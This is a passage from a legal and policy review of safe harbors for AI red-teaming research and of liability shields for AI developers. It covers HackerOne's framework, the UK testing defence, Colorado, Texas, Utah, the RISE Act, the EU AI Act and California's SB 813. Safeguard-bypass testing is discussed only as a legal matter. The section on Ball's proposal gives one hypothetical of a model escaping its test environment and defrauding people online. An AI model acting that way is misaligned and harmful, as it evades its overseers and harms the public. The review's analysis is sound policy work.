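| Meta | Security and some privacy research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | No explicit legal promise, but permission to stress-test if the tester reported the results | No | No |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
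| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI's entry was broader than the others because the company had added model vulnerabilities and academic safety research to its terms after reading an early draft of the paper, which is direct evidence that the proposal influenced it. An open letter asking for the same protections gathered more than 350 signatures, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

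Two years later, the leading developers still kept outside testing under fairly close control. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) described their policies as of January. Anthropic defined good faith as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability. Testers could do only the minimum needed to prove it existed, and had to notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic accepted that researchers may publish, and asked only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI commissioned much of its outside testing through a network of red-teamers it selected, some of whom worked as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also took applications for research on safety and misuse through a separate program.

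Commissioned testers have permission for the work a company assigns them, but that is of little use to researchers who want to study a question the company would rather avoid. Other technology companies also limit their protections to security research. IBM (2025) limits its safe harbor policy to the testing or investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability."

### What government has granted

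In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law. A later administration could also withdraw it without congressional approval.

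Its definition also leaves out a good deal of AI research. Suppose a researcher sends thousands of invented job applications to an AI hiring tool to see whether it scores Black applicants lower. An attacker gains nothing from a biased score, so it would be hard to call it a security flaw. Privacy research is a less clear case. If a tester gets a model to repeat someone's medical details from its training data, the leak may count as both a privacy flaw and a security flaw.

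The bias researcher probably has less to fear from an anti-hacking law, because they used the tool only in the ordinary way. But submitting invented applicants may well breach the terms of service, and the Justice Department's policy doesn't protect against a contract claim or a suspended account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) found the same gap in Congress's approach, which encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

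The Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. A 2023 petition asked it to exempt research into bias in generative AI, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged it to extend its existing exemption for security research to AI safety. In October 2024 the Office declined to exempt AI research. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not change. This suggested that many testers had less to fear from the statute than they had thought, but the decision gave no protection to testers whose methods do bypass an access control.

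*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states, including four that had become law. None contained a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. The review was mainly about people who use AI to test other systems, for instance to sort the results of a network scan that a client has ordered. None of the bills penalizes these testers, but several require large developers to plan for AI-assisted or AI-run cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that this gives developers one more reason to refuse requests that resemble hacking, but acknowledges that they were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

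Connecticut's law comes closest to helping researchers who test AI systems. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization and that damages data or a system, so a test done with the owner's consent is not a cyberattack. But the developer can still treat the tester's request as misuse and refuse it.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs programs in which organizations invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. It had asked the Justice Department how the 2022 policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." On January 20, 2026, the company introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which any of its customers can adopt.

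An adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, explains that these commitments cover tests of a model's behavior, including attempts to bypass its safeguards or produce unintended outputs. The commitments fill much of the gap that the older security policies left and closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal. They do less to protect researchers from suspension, because an exemption from the terms of service does not give them an appeal or a deadline for getting an account back.

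HackerOne also holds that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted practice in the field. Once the protection applies, the company cannot withdraw it retroactively. The guide names no neutral person to settle disagreements, so an unresolved dispute would presumably go to a judge, who could at least consult the company's written authorization.

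The safe harbor is limited because it is a promise by one company. HackerOne (2026) restricts it to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A bank that built its chatbot on another company's model could authorize tests of the chatbot but not of the underlying model, and the model's developer could still suspend the account involved. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change which systems a company's testing program covers, so a developer could display the badge while excluding its most important model. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. An owner's consent would make a charge of unauthorized access much harder to prove, but it is no defense when the test produces something illegal to possess.

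### Authorized testing for abuse imagery

Sexual images of children are the clearest example. A developer that wants to know whether its image model can produce them would have to try. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers in Britain could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images, even for safety testing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organization, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

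The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, increases researchers' legal exposure by creating a new offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool built or adapted to generate child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offense was not yet in force when the Act passed. The Act also contains a "technology testing defence." According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), this lets a minister permit relevant organizations to possess such tools for purposes such as finding out what they can do.

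Before authorizing any testers under the Act, the minister must make regulations and Parliament must approve them, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025. The minister can then authorize particular testers, such as AI developers or the Internet Watch Foundation, without a further vote. The government designed the power to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent as well as child abuse material.

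The regulations can attach conditions to each authorization, charge fees to cover the cost of supervision, and let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. This is harsher than Section 512, under which a company that fails to meet a condition only loses its protection. The government argued that it might need a criminal penalty because the material is sensitive and the underlying offenses are serious.

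Unlike the American proposal, this system has the minister decide in advance who may test, and the tester stays under supervision throughout. That makes sense where creating the material is itself the harm that the law is meant to prevent, since a court can't wait to see what a self-described researcher does with it. Authorized testers also know their legal position before they begin. However, the system doesn't protect researchers whom the minister hasn't chosen. They might try another defense in the Act, which protects people who prove that they possessed an image-generating tool in order to prevent or investigate crime, but they would find out whether it worked only after a prosecutor had charged them.

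### Evidence that the risk deters research

The evidence that legal risk has stopped AI research is thin. Longpre and 22 coauthors drew on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and ran no survey. They described researchers who put off projects until someone else had tried something similar, shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder tests, such as text prompts instead of more provocative images. Research also clustered on OpenAI's models, which were popular and loosely policed, and on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test without risking a suspension. That pattern fits the theory that fear of suspension affects which models researchers study, but they may also have chosen Llama because it was free and easy to modify.

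The paper acknowledges that everyone in these discussions had chosen to do safety research, so the sample left out people whom the risks had deterred altogether. The sample could therefore understate the problem, but it could also overstate it, since people who have had trouble with a company are more likely to campaign for protection. The paper's firmest number comes from a related field. More than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit from Elon Musk, according to a 2023 news report.

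A year later, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) introduced a follow-up paper in which 34 researchers argued that many flaws in AI systems are never reported, or are reported to only one developer when several have the same problem. One cause was missing legal protection, and another was that researchers had nowhere suitable to send a report, which a safe harbor would not fix. The paper included draft legal language for companies to adopt, and proposed a standard report form and a center that would pass each report to every affected company.

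Adoption is equally hard to measure. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic and General Motors among the users of its platform but did not include the number of companies that had adopted the AI safe harbor. That number may be low because customers have to select the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for security research by default in every new program. A count of adopters would not show whether researchers do more as a result. That would require comparing reports of bias and other non-security flaws before and after a company adopts the safe harbor, and the center that Longpre and Appel describe could collect the data.

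## Liability protection for following a standard

Technical standards for AI are mostly voluntary, including the AI Risk Management Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A legislature can give such a document legal weight by naming it in a statute and promising some liability protection to companies that follow it. The drafters then have to decide which version counts, which other standards qualify, and whether a company must follow the whole document or only most of it.

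Colorado tried this in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), but repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). By then, Texas had enacted a looser version of the Colorado law's defenses in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (House Bill 452, 2025) covers only mental health chatbots and lists the required practices in its own text. In Congress, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would protect developers that publish certain documents about their products.

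| Law | Protected party | Claim blocked | Condition | Who must prove it | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's presumption | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | The attorney general's claim that the company did not take reasonable care | Meeting the statute's own duties and the attorney general's rules | Not stated for the condition; the attorney general must then disprove reasonable care | Evidence that the company was careless anyway |
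| Colorado's defense | The same companies, and any other defendant | Any action by the attorney general under the statute | Finding and curing the violation, and otherwise following recognized frameworks | The defendant | Failing to cure, or not following the frameworks |
| Texas's discovery defense | Any defendant | The attorney general's action under the statute | Discovering the violation in one of four ways | Not stated | Nothing stated |
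| Utah's defense | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | An action under two provisions of the professional licensing law | Filing a safety policy, keeping records and following the policy | The supplier | Any breach of the policy at the time of the alleged violation |
| RISE Act (a bill) | Developers | Civil claims over errors when professionals use the product | Publishing a model card, a model specification and guidance for professionals | Not stated | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm |

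### Colorado's presumption and defense

Colorado's law covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the statute added specific duties. A developer had to give its customers documents on its training data, testing and known limitations, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. Most deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system every year, and tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

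If a company did all this, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. But the company had to do these things whether or not it wanted the presumption. The wording was also circular, because the presumption required compliance with the whole section, including the duty of reasonable care itself. A court would probably have read the condition as covering only the specific duties, since otherwise the presumption would have had no effect.

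To use the affirmative defense, a company had to discover and cure its violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, red teaming, or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with both the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. It could instead follow another recognized framework that was at least roughly as strict as the statute, or one the attorney general had chosen.

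Suppose an employer's testers found that its hiring software ranked qualified applicants with limited English too low, which the statute counted as discrimination. The employer would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. That duty alone would have given the employer a reason not to test, because the report would come close to admitting a violation. With the defense, an employer that fixed the software and followed the frameworks could report the problem with much less fear of a penalty. But the statute did not define "cure", so it is unclear whether the employer would also have had to reconsider applicants it had already rejected.

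Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued, and nobody else could enforce the statute. They would not have applied if an applicant sued under an existing civil rights law, so the threat of private lawsuits would have remained a reason to do more than the frameworks required.

### Texas's looser version

IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reported that Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas law on June 22, 2025. Most of the law's prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not build or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on a group is not enough to prove that intent. A hiring tool that accidentally screened out older applicants would not breach the Texas law, though it could have breached Colorado's.

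A company's baseline liability under the law is fairly small. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and makes any necessary changes to its internal policies. Companies get this chance to fix violations whether or not they follow a standard.

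Texas also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, but unlike Colorado it sets no condition, so even a company with no safety program gets the presumption. This may not help defendants much, since none of the law's prohibitions depends on whether a company was careful. The law also protects a defendant whose system someone else uses in a prohibited way. That protection is unconditional too, with no exception for a developer that ignored warnings about a customer.

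The third protection is the one connected to a standard. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation in any of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile (a companion to its main framework) or another nationally or internationally recognized framework

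To qualify for protection in Texas, a company needs to follow a framework only if it finds the problem through internal review, not if its testers or customers find it. Unlike Colorado, Texas does not require an alternative framework to be as strict as the statute.

This defense also omits the word "cure". Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation through red teaming and did nothing about it. A court might avoid that result by treating the company's later, knowing conduct as a new violation that testing had not uncovered, but the text is unclear on this point.

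It is hard to think of a case in which following NIST's guidance would decide the outcome. The company must have found the violation through an internal review, not a test or a complaint, and then failed to fix it within the 60 days. It is also odd for a company to discover something it intended, though the managers of a large company might discover what a few employees had intended. The defense fits better with Texas's older rule on biometric data, which requires consent before a business captures a face scan or fingerprint for a commercial purpose. Breaking that rule now also violates the AI law. If a retailer's internal review found that its cameras had scanned thousands of faces without consent, and a court decided that the retailer could not cure this, following the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework could spare it a penalty of at least $80,000 per violation. Even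 then, the attorney general could presumably sue under the older biometric law, where the defense would not apply.

Texas therefore gives companies some reason to test their systems and listen to complaints, but very little reason to adopt a risk management framework.

### Utah's filed policy

Utah's law covers generative AI chatbots that hold the kind of conversation a person would have with a licensed therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or leads a reasonable person to believe they can. The law requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and it bars the supplier from selling users' messages or using them to choose which outside products to advertise. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation, and the affirmative defense does not apply to these fines.

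The defense applies only to actions under two provisions of the state's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct. A supplier whose chatbot appears to provide therapy could use the defense if accused of practicing without a license. The law also states that the defense does not make the chatbot a licensed therapist. Someone harmed by the chatbot's advice can still sue for negligence, and the supplier cannot use the defense against that claim.

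To qualify, a supplier must write a safety policy, put it into practice and file it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing. It must also keep records of the underlying AI models, the training data, its privacy practices and its continuing safety work. The policy must state the chatbot's purpose and limits and describe fifteen procedures, including involving licensed therapists in development, responding in real time when someone is in acute danger, and putting users' mental health ahead of engagement or profit. The supplier must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterward to ensure that its output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human, though the law does not specify how to measure this.

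The bill's operative text gives suppliers that comply an affirmative defense, although the introductory summary says the bill creates "rebuttable presumptions." An affirmative defense is less generous than a presumption because the supplier has to prove every part of it, including that it was following all of its own policy at the time of the alleged violation.

Requiring a supplier to follow its own policy may encourage vague policies. A supplier that promises human review of every alarming conversation within five minutes loses the defense if the review takes six, while one that promises a "prompt" review can argue that it complied. The Division must accept filings and may charge for them, but the law does not require it to approve policies or reject weak ones.

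### The RISE Act, clause by clause

The state laws protect companies mainly from government enforcement. The RISE Act would block lawsuits by injured people, which makes it a liability shield in the full sense. (An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed a shield for developers of the most advanced models.)

The immunity covers errors in an AI product when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. These professionals have specialized training and a license, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgment when using tools. The immunity applies when a doctor consults a diagnostic system while treating a patient, but not when a patient asks a chatbot directly. The bill defines an error as a false, misleading or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", or a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do. The immunity therefore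 extends to harm the developer should have foreseen, which is the usual subject of a negligence claim.

In return, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers", so a card with little detail is enough if every other company's card is similar. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the system prompt (text that the model receives but users do not see), any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

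The definition of a developer includes a company that sells a product under its own name even if it did not build the underlying technology. A legal software company that builds its product on another company's model, for example, might not have access to the instructions for that model's raters. It could then struggle to publish a complete specification unless its supplier cooperated.

Developers may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and they must justify each redaction in writing. The bill names no agency to review these justifications, so a court hearing a lawsuit would probably be the first to review a redaction.

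A further clause denies immunity for recklessness and willful misconduct. Ordinary carelessness remains protected.

A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Under the bill's text, a developer that misses this deadline loses the shield only if the missed update is the proximate cause of a harm that occurs after the deadline. VentureBeat (2025) described the rule more broadly, reporting that a developer that missed the deadline would lose the shield. Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its system overlooks a certain kind of tumor. The deadline is July 1, so a patient whose tumor the system misses on June 20 cannot sue unless the developer was reckless. If the system misses a patient's tumor on July 10 and the developer has not published an update, the patient can sue but has to connect the injury to the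 missing update. If the doctor never read the documents, the developer will argue that an update would have changed nothing.

The immunity would override state law, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use of the product outside professional work. The remaining clauses leave unrelated immunities unchanged and set a starting date of December 1, 2025.

A press release from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals keep their duty to verify the AI's output. But if a doctor checks the output as carefully as a reasonable doctor would and a patient is still harmed, the patient bears the loss, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune.

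The RISE Act also differs from the shields in the earlier worked example in requiring disclosure rather than a level of care. In that example, a developer liable for all the harm it caused chose extra care, at a total cost of $29 million. If publishing the documents cost $1 million, its cheapest option under this shield would be to publish them and spend nothing on care, which would raise the risk of an accident from 1.5% to 4%. The recklessness clause would probably rule out anything that extreme, and a hospital that read an alarming model card could buy a different product. The bill relies heavily on that second check, so its effect on safety depends on whether professionals read the documents and can act on them.

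Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose team advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively endorsed it with three reservations, according to VentureBeat. Thirty days could be too long in a crisis. Companies might redact too much, so he wanted them to explain how each redaction served the public interest. And because participation is voluntary, a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. The risk of that choice depends on how easily people can sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, Representative Lori Trahan's proposal to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If Congress passed something like it, companies that kept their specifications secret would face more liability, and a shield like the RISE Act's would be worth more.

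Neither bill is law. Lummis introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after the introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* also shows the bill in committee. The bill's proposed starting date has passed, and the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

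### Standards as proof in the EU

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies can follow technical standards to help show that they meet the law's requirements. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. These requirements are broad, so the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards that spell them out. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a "harmonized" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed under Article 40 to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

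The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A provider may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way, but once the requirements apply, it must meet them with or without the presumption. Providers that violate them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for most companies, whichever is higher). By contrast, a developer that declined the RISE Act's offer would have no duty to publish anything.

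Using a harmonized standard can also simplify approval. For certain biometric systems, a provider that has applied the standards in full can generally assess its own product, while one that has not must bring in an outside body. Following the standard saves time and reduces uncertainty, but it does not protect the provider from damages claims by people the system injures. The provider therefore still has a reason to do more than the standard requires, as in economic models that combine regulation with liability.

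Like the EU's, Colorado's presumption rested on duties that companies had to meet anyway. But Colorado tied it to the duties listed in the statute itself, while the EU ties its presumption to a detailed outside standard.

### Compliance on paper

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 describe how an organization should manage risk by assigning responsibility, looking for possible harms, measuring them, deciding how to respond and keeping records. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for a diagnostic system or a passing score on a safety test. NIST's framework advises organizations to stop work on a system with unacceptable risks, but largely leaves them to decide how much risk to tolerate.

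An employer could therefore test its hiring software, find that it ranks older applicants lower, record the result, assign a manager to the problem, decide the risk is tolerable and keep using the software. The records might well satisfy an auditor, but the applicants would be no better off than if nobody had run the test.

Defenders of these laws can reply that a court can examine more than a company's paperwork. Pfeiffer (2023), in *First, Do No Harm*, proposed a safe harbor that depends on this kind of review. A developer would have to prove that it had used contemporary best practices to reduce foreseeable harms, and its documented process would have to be judged sound. A developer that met these conditions would get only time to fix the problem and a smaller penalty. Because the practices must be contemporary, a company could not rely on an outdated standard.

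Colorado's law left the most room for such scrutiny. The attorney general could rebut the presumption by showing that a company with complete records had still been careless. A deployer's risk program had to be "reasonable" in light of the recognized frameworks, the deployer's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. The employer in the example could not have used the affirmative defense because it had found the problem but had not fixed it.

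Under the "substantially complies" standard in Texas, a court can judge how much of a framework the company followed, but not whether the resulting decisions were sensible. The other ways to qualify for the discovery defense require only that the company found the violation, not that it managed risk well.

A Utah court can check whether a supplier did what its policy promised, and a policy that the supplier never put into practice does not support the defense. It is less clear whether the court can reject a weak policy, because the defense has no general reasonableness requirement. The state could still argue that token testing does not "ensure" that the chatbot is as safe as a therapist, as the law requires.

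Under the RISE Act, a judge could ask whether the developer's model card was as rigorous as other companies', whether a redaction hid safety information, and whether the developer was reckless. The judge could not remove the immunity on the ground that a reasonable developer would have fixed the product before selling it. A developer that accurately disclosed a serious flaw would often be in a stronger legal position than one that reduced the flaw but published an incomplete specification.

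Under Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, regulators rather than courts deal with high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national authority finds such a system, it must order the company to remove the danger.

Closer scrutiny makes the protection less certain, as with the presumption in the worked example. A company with perfect records could still have faced a dispute in Colorado over whether its care was reasonable. The RISE Act is easier for judges to apply, because comparing a model card with other companies' cards is simpler than deciding whether a diagnostic system was ready for use. But it also gives the developer less reason to make the system safe.

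## Liability protection for certification by an independent body

In one safe harbor design, a government licenses private organizations to examine AI developers. Developers can volunteer for an examination, and those that pass get liability protection. This puts an outside check before anything goes wrong, whereas a company that follows a technical standard usually checks its own compliance, and a court reviews the result only after something has gone wrong.

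The idea grew out of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They proposed that governments decide what results they want from regulation and license private regulators to achieve them. Each covered company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one and switch, so the regulators would compete on price and methods.

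Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, adapted the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Participation is voluntary in his version, so he proposes a liability shield as the incentive for developers to join.

### From license to revocation

In Ball's scheme, a legislature creates a commission. In a federal version, its members might include the directors of NIST and the White House science office, and outsiders appointed by Congress and the president. The commission licenses certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. It can investigate them and periodically reviews their licenses, but Ball would not give it broad power to make rules, because he worries about political interference.

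Each certifier then writes and publishes its own safety and security standards. These might cover how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, or how the developer watches for illicit requests. Certifiers could specialize, for example in startups selling AI agents or in developers that let anyone download their models.

A developer that opts in has to meet its certifier's standards and pass an audit every year. Ball argues that regulation should cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for a single version would soon be out of date.

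Certification gives a developer legal protection, which the developer can lose in two ways. The certifier can withdraw the protection if the developer stops complying. The commission can also revoke the license of a negligent certifier, such as one that ignores violations, and every developer approved by that certifier then loses its protection.

### What the shield covers

Ball proposes protecting certified developers from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful acts that cause injury or loss) when someone else misuses their models and causes harm. If a criminal used one of these models to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

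An injured employee could still sue a certified developer, and so could anyone with a claim under a statute, such as a civil rights or consumer protection law. The developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people online.

An AI agent might also cause harm while carrying out a customer's ordinary instruction. Nobody has misused the model in that case, so the shield, read literally, would not apply. This gap could matter a great deal to developers as customers give agents more freedom.

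Ball singles out misuse because he sees AI as a platform, like the telephone network or the electricity grid. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Negligence usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and Ball argues that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, even if a smaller company that built a product on the larger company's model was more to blame.

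The comparison with telephones is limited because a phone company can do little to stop a fraudulent call, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can monitor others. Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes such monitoring. He also criticizes lawsuits because only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. But that program pays people who can't sue in the usual way, and his proposal includes no similar compensation fund.

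Ball offers two weaker forms of protection as fallbacks. The first is the damage threshold described earlier, above which the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or nothing. A neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit, because the shield is meant to prevent the trial that would normally establish the amount. The second would replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims. This would cover more kinds of harm but protect less against each, and Ball expects some companies would then decline to join.

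### How California's bill lost its shield

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill whose first full version went well beyond Ball's proposal. The table shows how the legal effect of certification, or later of an audit, changed across versions of the bill.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defense to claims of personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Any defendant |
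| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developers |
| January 2026 | None | Nobody |
| September 2026, as signed | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case | Not limited |

The March 2025 version also covered harms other than misuse, and it protected even reckless companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the software's developer. The committee warned that businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers in certified products, so that nobody could later accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

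The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that only developers could use. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption therefore offered developers very little protection, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence would have defeated the presumption.

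The appropriations committee held the bill back on May 23, 2025, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom planned to return with a different type of legal protection. But the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) for the new version included no legal protection. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the framework "lacks clear incentives." The Senate passed the bill in January 2026 by 31 votes to 7.

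One of the summer amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added the sentence about evidence. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer may therefore not have to argue over whether the jury can hear about the audit. The sentence probably adds little else, since courts could already consider safety standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had pointed this out in opposing the original defense.

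Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for choosing certifiers, which the law calls independent verification organizations. A companion law sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it did not want California to have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

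### Bills in other states and Congress

Ohio's House Bill 628 is closer to the original plan. According to an Ohio Legislature analysis, the state attorney general would license certifiers, and a company would get a rebuttable presumption against liability if a verified system injured someone or damaged property. A committee held hearings on the bill on March 3 and 11, 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page.

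Other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia's governor signed a measure in April 2026 that only orders a study. It passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, Fathom (2026) reported. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* gave a legislative commission until November 1, 2026 to report on whether the state should adopt such a framework and, if so, whether it could license the certifiers. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot program in May, according to Fathom. A Minnesota bill to license certifiers went to a House committee on March 23, and FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026) shows no later action.

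The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in Congress in June 2026, would make the use of licensed certifiers compulsory. Large developers of advanced models would have to hire one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois's legislature also chose compulsory audits. Fathom praised a later federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, for licensing competing certifiers and holding them and developers to one public standard. That bill was still a proposal in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

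Legislators have thus kept the private certifiers more often than they have kept the liability shield. A compulsory system doesn't need a shield to attract developers. California's system is voluntary and offers no shield, so it depends on customers, insurers or investors asking for audits. Ball thinks an official certificate could be valuable for a company's reputation, especially when selling to regulated industries. If he is right, developers may not need a reward as large as the shield to seek certification.

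### The SAFETY Act of 2002

The United States already has a program that limits companies' liability in exchange for a safety review. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed to stop an attack. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act (SAFETY Act).

A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product itself and grants one of two levels of protection. At the lower level, called designation, the department sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller cannot owe more than that after an attack. Plaintiffs also cannot get punitive damages. The higher level, called certification, requires the department to find that the product performs as intended and is safe to use. Courts then presume that the seller is immune, and a plaintiff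 can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

The Department of Homeland Security has approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. Companies evidently think the liability protection is worth applying for. But it takes effect only if the secretary determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, so the courts have not settled how well it works.

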